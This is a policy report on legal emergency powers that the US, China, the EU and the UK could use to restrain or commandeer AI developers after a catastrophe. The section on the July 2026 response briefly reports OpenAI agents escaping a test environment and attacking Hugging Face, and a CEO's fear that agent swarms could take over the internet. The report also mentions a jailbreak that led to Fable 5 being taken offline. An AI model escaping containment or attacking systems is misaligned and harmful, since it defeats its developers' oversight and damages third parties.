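Suppose hackers use AI to black out several American cities, and the president orders every company in the country to stop training models above a certain size. The order's category would depend mainly on which law the president cited.

If the president used the DPA's power to allocate scarce materials, and made the findings the Act requires, the government would argue that the order belongs in the first category. The companies would reply that Congress gave the president power to share out chips in a shortage, not to stop people from using them. If the judges agreed with the companies, the statute would not authorize the order, and it would fall into one of the weaker categories.

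An order that no statute authorizes would probably begin in the second category, since Congress has passed no law on who may train a large model. Congress could change that without enacting a law. In the steel case, the justices counted Congress's rejection of a seizure power against Truman. If Congress voted down a bill like the AI Kill Switch Act, the shutdown bill from July 2026, the vote could weaken a later president's case in the same way. It would mean less if Congress never voted on the bill.

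A shutdown law could also limit the president. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman in the steel seizure case, thought the Constitution gives a president extensive authority in a grave emergency, but only where Congress has not laid down a procedure. If Congress allowed shutdowns only after an incident that met a statutory definition, a president who ordered one earlier would fall into Justice Robert Jackson's third category, acting against the will of Congress.

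The scale of the catastrophe might also matter. Justice Harold Burton, another member of the majority, noted that the Supreme Court was not deciding what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. Burton, Clark and the three dissenters were five of the nine justices, and each either accepted a presidential emergency power or left the question open for a worse crisis. *Youngstown* is therefore less certain to block an order in the first days after an attack than its reputation suggests.

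### The tariff ruling

In February 2025 Donald Trump began using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then set duties of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the nearly 50 years since Congress passed it.

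The Supreme Court ended these tariffs on February 20, 2026, ruling six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, and the government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating imports. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Many laws let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

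Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive branch to show clear authorization from Congress when it claims vast power. The government argued that emergency laws should be exempt because Congress writes them broadly so that presidents can deal with the unexpected. Roberts rejected the exemption, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noting that the first IEEPA emergency, over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in force.

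Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the tariffs were illegal, but thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to show it. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Three votes do not make a binding precedent, but a majority had already rejected a very similar argument about emergency laws in 2023, when it blocked Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt.

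The importers' victory reduced the president's power over tariffs but did not remove it. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law is much narrower, with a maximum rate of 15% and a limit of 150 days.

### Evictions and vaccines

Two rulings from the pandemic show how the justices treat an emergency measure that strays from the subject of the law behind it.

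In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. It argued that evicted people would move in with others and spread COVID-19. The CDC relied on a 1944 public health law that lets officials take measures against contagious disease, and gives fumigation and pest extermination as examples. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the ban by six votes to three. The majority thought a law about such direct measures did not let the agency control the relationship between landlords and tenants.

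In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered employers with at least 100 workers to require vaccination or weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million people. The Court blocked it in January 2022, again by six to three, because people can catch COVID-19 anywhere and Congress had given OSHA authority over workplace hazards, not public health in general.

On the same day, however, the Court voted five to four to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that receive federal health money. A government can often set conditions for institutions it funds that it could not impose on everyone.

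### How the doctrine would apply to AI

An order that stopped all frontier training would clearly raise a major question, given how much companies spend on AI and how long Congress has argued over regulating it. A president who relied on IEEPA, or on the Communications Act's provisions about electronic devices, would be using old statutory language for a new and enormous purpose, as Trump did with tariffs.

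The DPA is easier to defend in court because it grants the priority and allocation powers explicitly. Presidents have used priority orders continually since the Korean War, so a company could hardly argue that the power is a new discovery. The Act also sets conditions on controlling a whole market, and Roberts treated such limits as a sign that Congress had meant to delegate a power over tariffs.

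A 1976 ruling also helps the government. In it, the Supreme Court let Gerald Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that allowed the president to "adjust" imports. The Court left that ruling in place in 2026, partly because the law gave the president such sweeping discretion. The DPA's allocation clause is similarly broad, applying in whatever manner and to whatever extent the president considers necessary.

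But an explicit power to do one thing does not extend to everything similar. OSHA had an explicit power to protect workers, and still could not use it against a danger they also faced at home. Courts would therefore probably uphold a rated order for computing time, and might uphold a cap on chips during a real shortage. They would be much less likely to uphold a ban on training imposed because the resulting model might be dangerous.

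The votes would be hard to predict because the justices split into three groups of three over the tariffs. If the president could connect an AI order to a foreign attack, the three dissenters might side with the government, but it would still need two more votes. Roberts left some room for that argument when he wrote that Congress may intend to give presidents substantial flexibility over national security.

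### Do judges defer in wartime?

Many lawyers assume that judges side with the government when the country is in danger. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) tested this assumption on about six decades of the Court's civil rights and liberties cases. Because wartime and peacetime cases may differ in their subjects or in the judges who hear them, the study matched wartime cases with otherwise similar peacetime ones and compared the outcomes.

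"The Supreme Court During Crisis: How War Affects Only Non-War Cases" found that the Court was substantially less likely to uphold a claimed right during a war or other international crisis. The effect appeared in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals, but the paper found no evidence of it in cases about the war itself. It suggests that in war cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether the president and Congress acted together, which is close to Justice Jackson's approach in *Youngstown*.

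War-related cases are rare, so the study could have missed a real effect. It covered individual rights cases, so a dispute over chips or export licenses might follow a different pattern. If the explanation is right, though, an AI company challenging an order after an attack would gain little from appealing to its rights and more from showing that Congress had not approved it.

### What happens before a court rules

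Even when the government loses, its order may have been in effect for a long time.

| Measure | Time from its start to the Supreme Court's ruling | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 55 days | The government had controlled the mills throughout |
| Eviction ban, 2020–21 | About 51 weeks, with a gap of a few days | Landlords had gone almost a year without being able to evict many tenants |
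| Workplace vaccine rule, 2021–22 | 69 days | Enforcement had barely begun |
| IEEPA tariffs, 2025–26 | Just over a year | Importers had paid more than $130 billion |

In June 2021 Justice Kavanaugh cast the deciding vote to leave the CDC's eviction ban in place, although he thought it was unlawful, because it had only a few weeks left to run. The CDC then issued a new version.

Lower courts can move faster. A district judge ruled against Truman after 22 days, but an appeals court suspended that decision within hours. In 2026, Judge Rita Lin took 27 days to suspend most of the measures against Anthropic. The license requirement for Fable 5 ended before any court ruled on it.

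Delay does more damage when the government's action is hard to reverse. The government can refund an illegal tariff, and a company can resume training if a court lifts an illegal halt after two months, though it will have lost time to its competitors. But if officials have used an illegal order to obtain a copy of a model's weights, a judge can tell them to delete it and will have trouble confirming that they did. A court also cannot undo the release of a dangerous model that the government rushed into use. In a dispute over weights, companies would have most reason to ask for an injunction in the first hours, when judges know least about the emergency.

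### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of both chambers, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of check, holding that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

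A president who declared an emergency will normally veto a resolution to end it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. A president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators, or of 146 members of a full House.

The closest test of Congress's power to end an emergency came in 2019, after Trump declared one to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, with 12 Republican senators in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. A second override attempt that autumn failed in the Senate. The only such resolution to become law ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, and it succeeded because Biden was willing to sign it.

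Most attempts do not get as far as a veto. In February 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end Trump's energy emergency by 52 votes to 47. The Act is supposed to guarantee a quick vote by giving committees 15 calendar days to report a resolution, but the majority can get around this deadline. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule under which the remaining days of that year's session did not count as calendar days for resolutions on the new tariff emergencies. This let members avoid voting on tariffs that were unpopular in many of their districts.

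Members of Congress sometimes move toward the president's position at the start of a major war. A resolution to end an emergency would therefore be least likely to pass just after a catastrophe, when the president was using the new powers most heavily.

### The DPA's expiry date

An expiry date shifts the advantage from the president to opponents, because the president needs Congress to renew the power and opponents only have to prevent a vote. Most of the powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) have an expiry date. In August, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave that date as September 30, 2026. By September 18, the deadline was December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). Trump had just argued that the DPA and existing national security laws gave the government enough power to deal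 with threats from AI.

The administration kept using the Act after September, announcing on October 8 that it planned to spend up to $150 million under Title III on oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Most of the Act will lapse at the December deadline unless Congress renews it again.

A lapse would end the government's power to issue new priority orders, allocate chips, fund production and demand information from AI companies. Companies would keep their antitrust defense for voluntary agreements and their protection from lawsuits for obeying an order.

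Congress let the Defense Production Act expire in October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and did not restore it until the following August. President George H. W. Bush filled part of the gap with other laws, including a section of the Selective Service Act that Justice Clark had said Truman could have used to seize the steel mills in 1952. That section lets the president place compulsory military orders and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill them.

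It is still in force, and is probably the closest thing in current law to a power to seize industry. But it covers only articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program. A general-purpose AI model hardly fits that description, although a version built only for the military might come closer. It would not help a president stop companies from training models.

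### Tying the Act to declared emergencies

In February 2026 Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced *H.R. 7688* (2026), a House bill to renew the DPA until 2031 and limit some of its powers. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. In June Davidson also tried to attach the House bill to the annual defense bill.

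Davidson's proposal, the House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would let the president use the Title I powers it covers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The government could not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

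The scope of the new condition is unclear. The Congressional Research Service reads it as a limit on all of Title I, but the amendment puts it in a subsection that now restricts only the power to control the general distribution of a material. If the condition is equally narrow, an agency could still place an ordinary rated order for computing time without any emergency, and the condition would apply only if the government tried to divide up the country's supply of chips.

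Even on the broader reading, the president could satisfy the condition by declaring an emergency, or perhaps by citing one of the roughly 50 already in force, most obviously the one over foreign hacking. A court could still ask whether the order addressed that emergency. The time limit might matter more, because a government that used chip allocation to hold back AI training would have to stop after about 18 months unless Congress gave it another power.

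The amendment would also remove the waiver that Trump used in April to bypass the normal conditions for spending on coal and the grid. If the government bought shares in a company under the DPA, its total stake would have to stay below 15%, so it could not use DPA money to buy control of an AI company.

### Can law restrain a president in a crisis?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who reject the idea that emergency powers ratchet upward, also doubt that legal limits do much to restrain presidents. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that judges and legislators defer to the executive in a crisis because they know less, act more slowly and fear being blamed for blocking something necessary. In their view, laws such as the National Emergencies Act fail because Congress writes them with loopholes or does not enforce them. They argue that politics restrains presidents instead, because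 presidents need public support and lose it if people stop believing that they use their powers in good faith.

Posner and Vermeule mostly approve of this deference. They see no reason to expect judges to make fewer mistakes than officials with better information, and a judge who wrongly blocks a measure during an attack may cause deaths.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, accepts that the executive needs unusual powers after an attack but wants to make them hard to keep. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he worried that each terrorist attack would lead a frightened legislature to pass more permanent restrictions. Under his proposal, the president could act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless a majority of Congress approved it for about two months. Another two months would require 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every later extension 80%.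 Members of the opposition would lead the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government would have to give them the information they need.

Under Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator," 21 senators could end an emergency after about six months, whereas today 34 senators can keep one going for as long as the president wants.

Posner and Vermeule object that Congress cannot bind itself. A majority that wants an emergency to continue but lacks the required 60% can change the law with the president's signature. Ackerman's supporters can reply that repealing a safeguard in public is politically harder than ignoring a renewal notice. There are examples for both sides in surveillance law. Congress made most of the temporary Patriot Act provisions permanent, but let the one on business records expire in 2020.

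The court cases count against the strongest form of the claim that law does not restrain presidents. Truman gave up the mills, and Trump gave up the IEEPA tariffs and relied on a weaker law instead. Posner and Vermeule could answer that both presidents were unpopular and that neither ruling came in the first weeks after an attack on American soil. The pandemic cases are limited in the same way, because the Court decided them after vaccines were widely available.

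Ackerman's scheme would suit a temporary takeover of computing power better than a halt to dangerous AI training. A shortage of chips for vaccine research may end in six months, but people will still be able to build dangerous models after that. Ackerman would expect Congress to use the time to pass an ordinary law, but 21 senators could end the halt before Congress passed one.

The scheme would also not cover the tools that the government has used most forcefully against AI companies. Neither the export letter that took Fable 5 offline nor the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic depended on a declared emergency, so Congress had no emergency to end or let lapse.

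## What emergency powers over AI do China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have?

China and the European Union, like the United States, can use much of their power over AI companies without invoking emergency law. Chinese officials can direct a company at any time, and the European Commission can order a risky model withdrawn from the market. British ministers normally have few powers over AI models, but a 2004 law gives them almost unlimited powers for 30 days in an emergency.

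### China's mobilization law

China's legislature passed the National Defense Mobilization Law in February 2010 to govern how the state turns the civilian economy to military use. It adopted a revision on August 28, 2026, that took effect on October 1. An official quoted in *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’: official* (Taipei Times, 2026) linked the revision to Xi Jinping's goal of unification with Taiwan.

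Under China's National Defense Mobilization Law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to mobilize, according to the official text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The president then issues the mobilization order, and the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission carry it out. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, those two bodies can act without waiting for the Standing Committee's decision and report to it at the same time.

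The threat can be to China's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or "development interests". The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) concludes that this wording may let China use the law short of war. That is plausible, but the change is smaller than it looks, because the 2010 law already had the shortcut for direct threats and China added development interests to the grounds for mobilization in its National Defense Law in 2020. After a pandemic or an industrial accident, officials would more naturally use the separate Emergency Response Law, which also lets them requisition property.

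### Requisitioning data centers and people

*中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (NPC Observer, 2026), the April draft revision of China's National Defense Mobilization Law, allows requisition once mobilization has begun and stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. A military unit tells the local government what it needs, and the government takes the property, registers it and gives the owner a receipt. It can take facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which would include a data center and its chips, but not people's homes or household necessities.

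The government must return the property after use and pay fair compensation for direct economic losses. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020) contains the same standard. Because the standard covers direct losses, a company that lost three months of training time might receive nothing for the customers it lost to competitors.

The final law added expropriation, which in Chinese law means the state takes permanent ownership. The Institute for the Study of War says this replaced requisition, but the chapter's title lists both.

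Model weights don't fit easily into a list of buildings and equipment. Another article, more useful to the government, requires any company that supplies technology, data or software for military research and production to put that work first during mobilization, much as an American company must with a rated order. It does not clearly require the company to hand over its weights.

The law gives the state much more control over people than the Defense Production Act does. Under the draft, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform "defense service" if called, which includes supporting military operations. The age limits do not apply to specialists needed for particular tasks. Under the final law, reservists due for call-up also need permission to leave the area where they are registered. An AI researcher in China could therefore find it much harder to resign in protest than one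 in California.

Article 8 directs the state to develop mobilization forces in "emerging fields" but does not name AI. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an article in the Chinese military press, one scholar interviewed includes AI among these fields, and another says mobilization now extends to data and the allocation of computing power.

Mobilization has no expiry date. When the threat has passed, the authorities must lift the measures through the same procedure they used to impose them.

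### How much does an emergency add?

The Chinese state can already do much of this in peacetime. Since 2023, companies have needed a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Communist Party committees operate inside large technology companies, and state funds hold small stakes with special rights in some of their subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Officials would have little need for a mobilization order to delay a model's release.

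Courts also limit emergency powers less in China than in the United States. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* notes that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Party. It also quotes Yang Tai-yuan, chairman of a Taiwanese security company, who calls the revised law "a blank check" that could extend to foreign companies operating in China.

But the power to give an order does not guarantee that anyone can carry it out quickly. Domino Theory cites a study by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which found that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, even though China makes about 70% of the world's drones. The main obstacle was organizing civilian companies for military work.

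Much of the revision addresses that problem. Companies must answer government surveys of resources that could be useful in a war, and officials must keep the results up to date. Companies with military production tasks must store the technology, data and software they would need, and hold regular drills. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* says the draft is meant to make sure that civilian enterprises such as AI developers support mobilization efficiently. For AI, then, an emergency would mainly let the government act faster and require people to work, and create a legal right to some compensation. It would add less to the government's power to stop a company from doing something.

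### The European Union's crisis laws

The EU has two recent laws for supply crises, and neither gives it much control over AI. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the Council, which represents the member governments, can activate a "crisis stage" only if a serious chip shortage is keeping essential products from critical sectors such as energy, health or defense. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must first propose it. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

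During that time the Commission can send priority-rated orders, similar to American rated orders, to chip factories that have a special status under the Act and to companies that agreed to take such orders in return for public money. The factory must receive a fair price. It can ask to be excused if it lacks the capacity or would suffer serious economic hardship, and its other customers cannot sue it for the resulting delays.

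The Commission could not use these orders to obtain many advanced AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. European factories mainly produce older types for cars and industrial machines. The Commission also could not use the orders to redirect chips already running in a data center, because they apply only to companies that make chips.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, is a response to the early weeks of COVID-19, when member states blocked mask exports to one another. The Council can declare an emergency for up to six months at a time if a sudden, exceptional event severely disrupts trade or movement within the EU. Many of the rules then limit what national governments can do, for instance by restricting border closures. The Commission can also ask companies to prioritize orders for essential goods. A company may refuse, but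 must honor the request once it accepts.

This second law excludes semiconductors, and its priority requests cover goods, not services such as computing time. It might help a data center get spare parts or technicians across a border, but it would not let the Commission take over the data center.

National governments have stronger powers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. The government had found a way to control the company's headquarters within days, but it could not control Nexperia's factory in China. China responded by blocking exports from that factory, and carmakers began to run short of basic chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19.

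### The AI Act's ordinary powers

The AI Act gives the Commission more power over AI models, which it can use without an emergency. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Joe Biden's reporting rule.

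The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. If they don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

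This is close to the power to block releases that Anthropic's chief executive wants in the United States. It is easier to defend than the June letter about Fable 5, because the law was written for AI models and requires the Commission to respect the company's procedural rights. But the Commission would struggle to evaluate a model and hear the company's response in an afternoon, and the Act has no separate fast procedure for an attack already in progress.

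The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, as well as AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, so officials may learn about a large training run before it ends, but they could not readily use the Act to stop it.

### Britain's emergency regulations

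Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. It lets the King, on the government's advice, make emergency regulations that can do anything an act of Parliament could, within limits. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can ban activities, requisition or destroy property with or without compensation, and create new crimes.

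The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. A threat to national security counts only if it comes from war or terrorism. Human welfare includes the supply of energy, money, food and water, as well as communications and health services. An AI system that was about to disable the power grid would qualify, because ministers can act before the damage occurs. The need for action must also be urgent, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow.

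Ministers could probably use these powers to close a data center, take over its computers or ban large training runs across the country. They could not impose military service or ban strikes. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with the Human Rights Act, which bans forced labor but makes an exception for emergencies "threatening the life or well-being of the community". That exception might allow ministers to order engineers to help shut down a dangerous system, but ordering them to build a new one would be much harder to justify.

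The regulations expire after 30 days, although the government can make new ones. They lapse sooner unless both houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Unlike an American president, the British government needs a vote to keep its emergency powers. Britain did not use Part 2 even during COVID-19, relying instead on a public health law and a new act of Parliament, so no court has decided how broad its powers are.

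### The proposed shutdown power

Some British lawmakers want a power specifically for AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centers under cybersecurity regulation. Operators would have to give regulators basic details, including their names and addresses, a minister explained in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026). The bill as introduced would also let ministers give regulated companies binding instructions when a cyber threat endangers national security.

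Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed going further. The amendment from Sobel, in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let the government give a minister power to shut down a data center or an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- A security breach or failure has affected an important computer network.
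- An AI system running in a data center caused it or contributed to it.
- The result is a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption to essential services.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. A data center could not reopen until its operator had reported what went wrong and taken steps to prevent it from happening again. The High Court could cancel or change some enforcement measures and award compensation. Operators would also need shutdown equipment, secure communication with the government and regular drills. These preparations may be the most useful measures, because Part 2 already provides a way to order a shutdown but doesn't ensure that anyone can carry it out.

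The amendment has a gap similar to the one in the American AI Kill Switch Act. It covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, so the power might not apply if an unreleased model escaped during testing.

ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, worked with Sobel on the amendment's text, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. More than ten members from several parties supported it. The House of Commons debated the bill on June 16, 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons evidently did not add a shutdown power, because Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed one in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) shows the bill in a Lords committee after mid-July, with the shutdown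 power still a proposal.

| Law | Who acts | Trigger | What it covers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: mobilization law | Standing Committee; cabinet and military commission if urgent | Threat to security, territory or development interests | Data centers, chips, software supply and staff | The authorities lift it when the threat passes |
| EU: Chips Act | Council activates, Commission orders | Severe chip shortage in critical sectors | Certain chip factories | After up to 12 months, unless extended |
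| EU: emergency and resilience act | Council activates, Commission requests | Sudden, severe disruption of the EU market | Essential goods, but not chips | After up to six months, unless extended |
| EU: AI Act | Commission | Breach of the rules or serious systemic risk | Models on the EU market | No fixed date |
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | King or senior minister | Serious threat to welfare, the environment or security | Almost anything in the UK, including data centers | After 30 days, or sooner without Parliament's approval |
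| UK: Sobel's proposal | Minister | Catastrophic risk from an AI system in use | Data centers and the AI systems they run | After an incident report and repairs |

### Where the developers are

China can do the most with its powers because it has several leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Their staff and headquarters are in China, so the government can direct both the development and the release of their models. Its control is incomplete because some Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, and anyone can keep using model weights that Chinese developers have already published.

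The EU's best-known AI developer is Mistral, a Paris company smaller than its American and Chinese competitors. The French government has more emergency power over Mistral than the European Commission does. France rewrote its defense requisition rules in 2023, and they now let the government requisition people, goods and services when a threat endangers essential national activities.

Google DeepMind, which leads the development of Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. In an emergency, British ministers could order its UK staff to stop work on a model. But Google could continue the project in California, where it has many other researchers, and the US government could give the company conflicting orders.

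For most other frontier models, European governments can block access but cannot guarantee it. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, European customers lost the model along with everyone else, and no European emergency law could have made Anthropic restore it. Discussing Britain's shutdown proposals, ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology.

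American companies serve some customers from data centers in Europe, so copies of their models' weights may be stored there. The British or French government could try to requisition one of those data centers in an emergency. It would probably still need the company's encryption keys and engineers to run the model, and the American government could order the company not to provide either.

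## After a catastrophe, would these powers restrain, commandeer or accelerate AI?

After a new catastrophe, the US president would probably speed up military and emergency uses of AI and, if people blamed AI for the disaster, also limit what the public and foreigners could use. An order to stop all frontier training looks unlikely in the first weeks, because no existing law clearly allows one and the current president doesn't want one. The evidence for all of this is thin, since the best test so far, an attack by AI agents in July 2026, was far from a catastrophe.

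### What would tip the direction

A government has most reason to restrain AI if people blame AI for the disaster. Experience with other technologies suggests the restraint might be brief. On September 11, 2001, hijackers used airliners as weapons, and the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Airlines began flying again two days later, and later that month Congress offered them $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, regulators stopped licensing new reactors for about a year but let most existing ones keep running.

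In both cases the country depended on the technology, and an agency already had the legal power to stop it. Americans increasingly depend on AI, but no agency has similar power over AI training.

Rivalry with China makes restraint less likely, because a president can stop American companies but not Chinese ones. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later President Donald Trump played the agreement down, saying he hadn't wanted to do anything because the United States was leading (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A disaster could make the channel more important if it frightened both governments equally, but probably not if one of them had caused it.

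A government that suddenly needs much more AI to respond to a catastrophe could delay the next frontier model rather than accelerate it. In an emergency, the government mostly needs to run existing models, and running them for millions of urgent tasks can require the same chips as training their successors.

If the disaster makes chips or electricity scarce, officials have to choose who gets them, and the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives them a familiar way to do it. A shortage also makes a limit on AI training easier to defend in court.

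Finally, the statutes leave many of the key findings to the president, so the president's beliefs matter. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump as an AI accelerationist from the start. He sees a race with China that America is winning, a building boom and a rising stock market, and has come to regard the boom as his own. A president with those beliefs would be slower than most to accept that AI had caused a disaster.

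### The response to the July 2026 attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on July 23 that the FBI had declined to comment. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. A month later OpenAI called the attack a warning shot to the world, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

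The administration did not publicly order OpenAI to stop anything. In June it had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that was not known to have harmed anyone, so the amount of damage doesn't explain the difference. The law explains part of it, because Anthropic was selling its model to foreigners, which gave the Commerce Department an argument based on exports, whereas OpenAI's agents were running in a company test. Anthropic had also refused a government request and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, while OpenAI had recently held back a model when officials asked.

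The strongest calls for restraint came from the companies. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited the July attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, writing that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness". The heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, also supported a slowdown, according to *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026).

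Within a week, subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued, claiming that an agreement to slow down broke antitrust law. A president who wanted the companies to coordinate could have offered them a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

On September 13, Trump warned against the slowdown but did not oppose all guardrails (Duster, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, 2026). The next day he went further, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

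But in the same series of posts, Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* reports that he also said his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things and would keep doing so. He counted the DPA among the government's powers, although Phillips notes that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models. Trump seems to object to rules that would bind every company in advance, but to want to keep the power to act against a particular company when he chooses.

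Congress did not step in. *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a divided response. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted Trump to call everyone to the White House and take the lead. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted decisive action and planned to discuss the Kill Switch Act with his party. Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were begging for regulation and suspected a Trojan horse.

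### From a hoax to some guardrails

On September 19 Trump promised to create an "AI Force" to watch for bad behavior, and said existing criminal and civil law could deal with it. Ten days later he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and with OpenAI's president. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord left open turning these steps into law, but Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth.

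The task force, named the "Super Intelligence Force", followed on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members, including Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump told it to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead and AI improves Americans' lives, but did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out.

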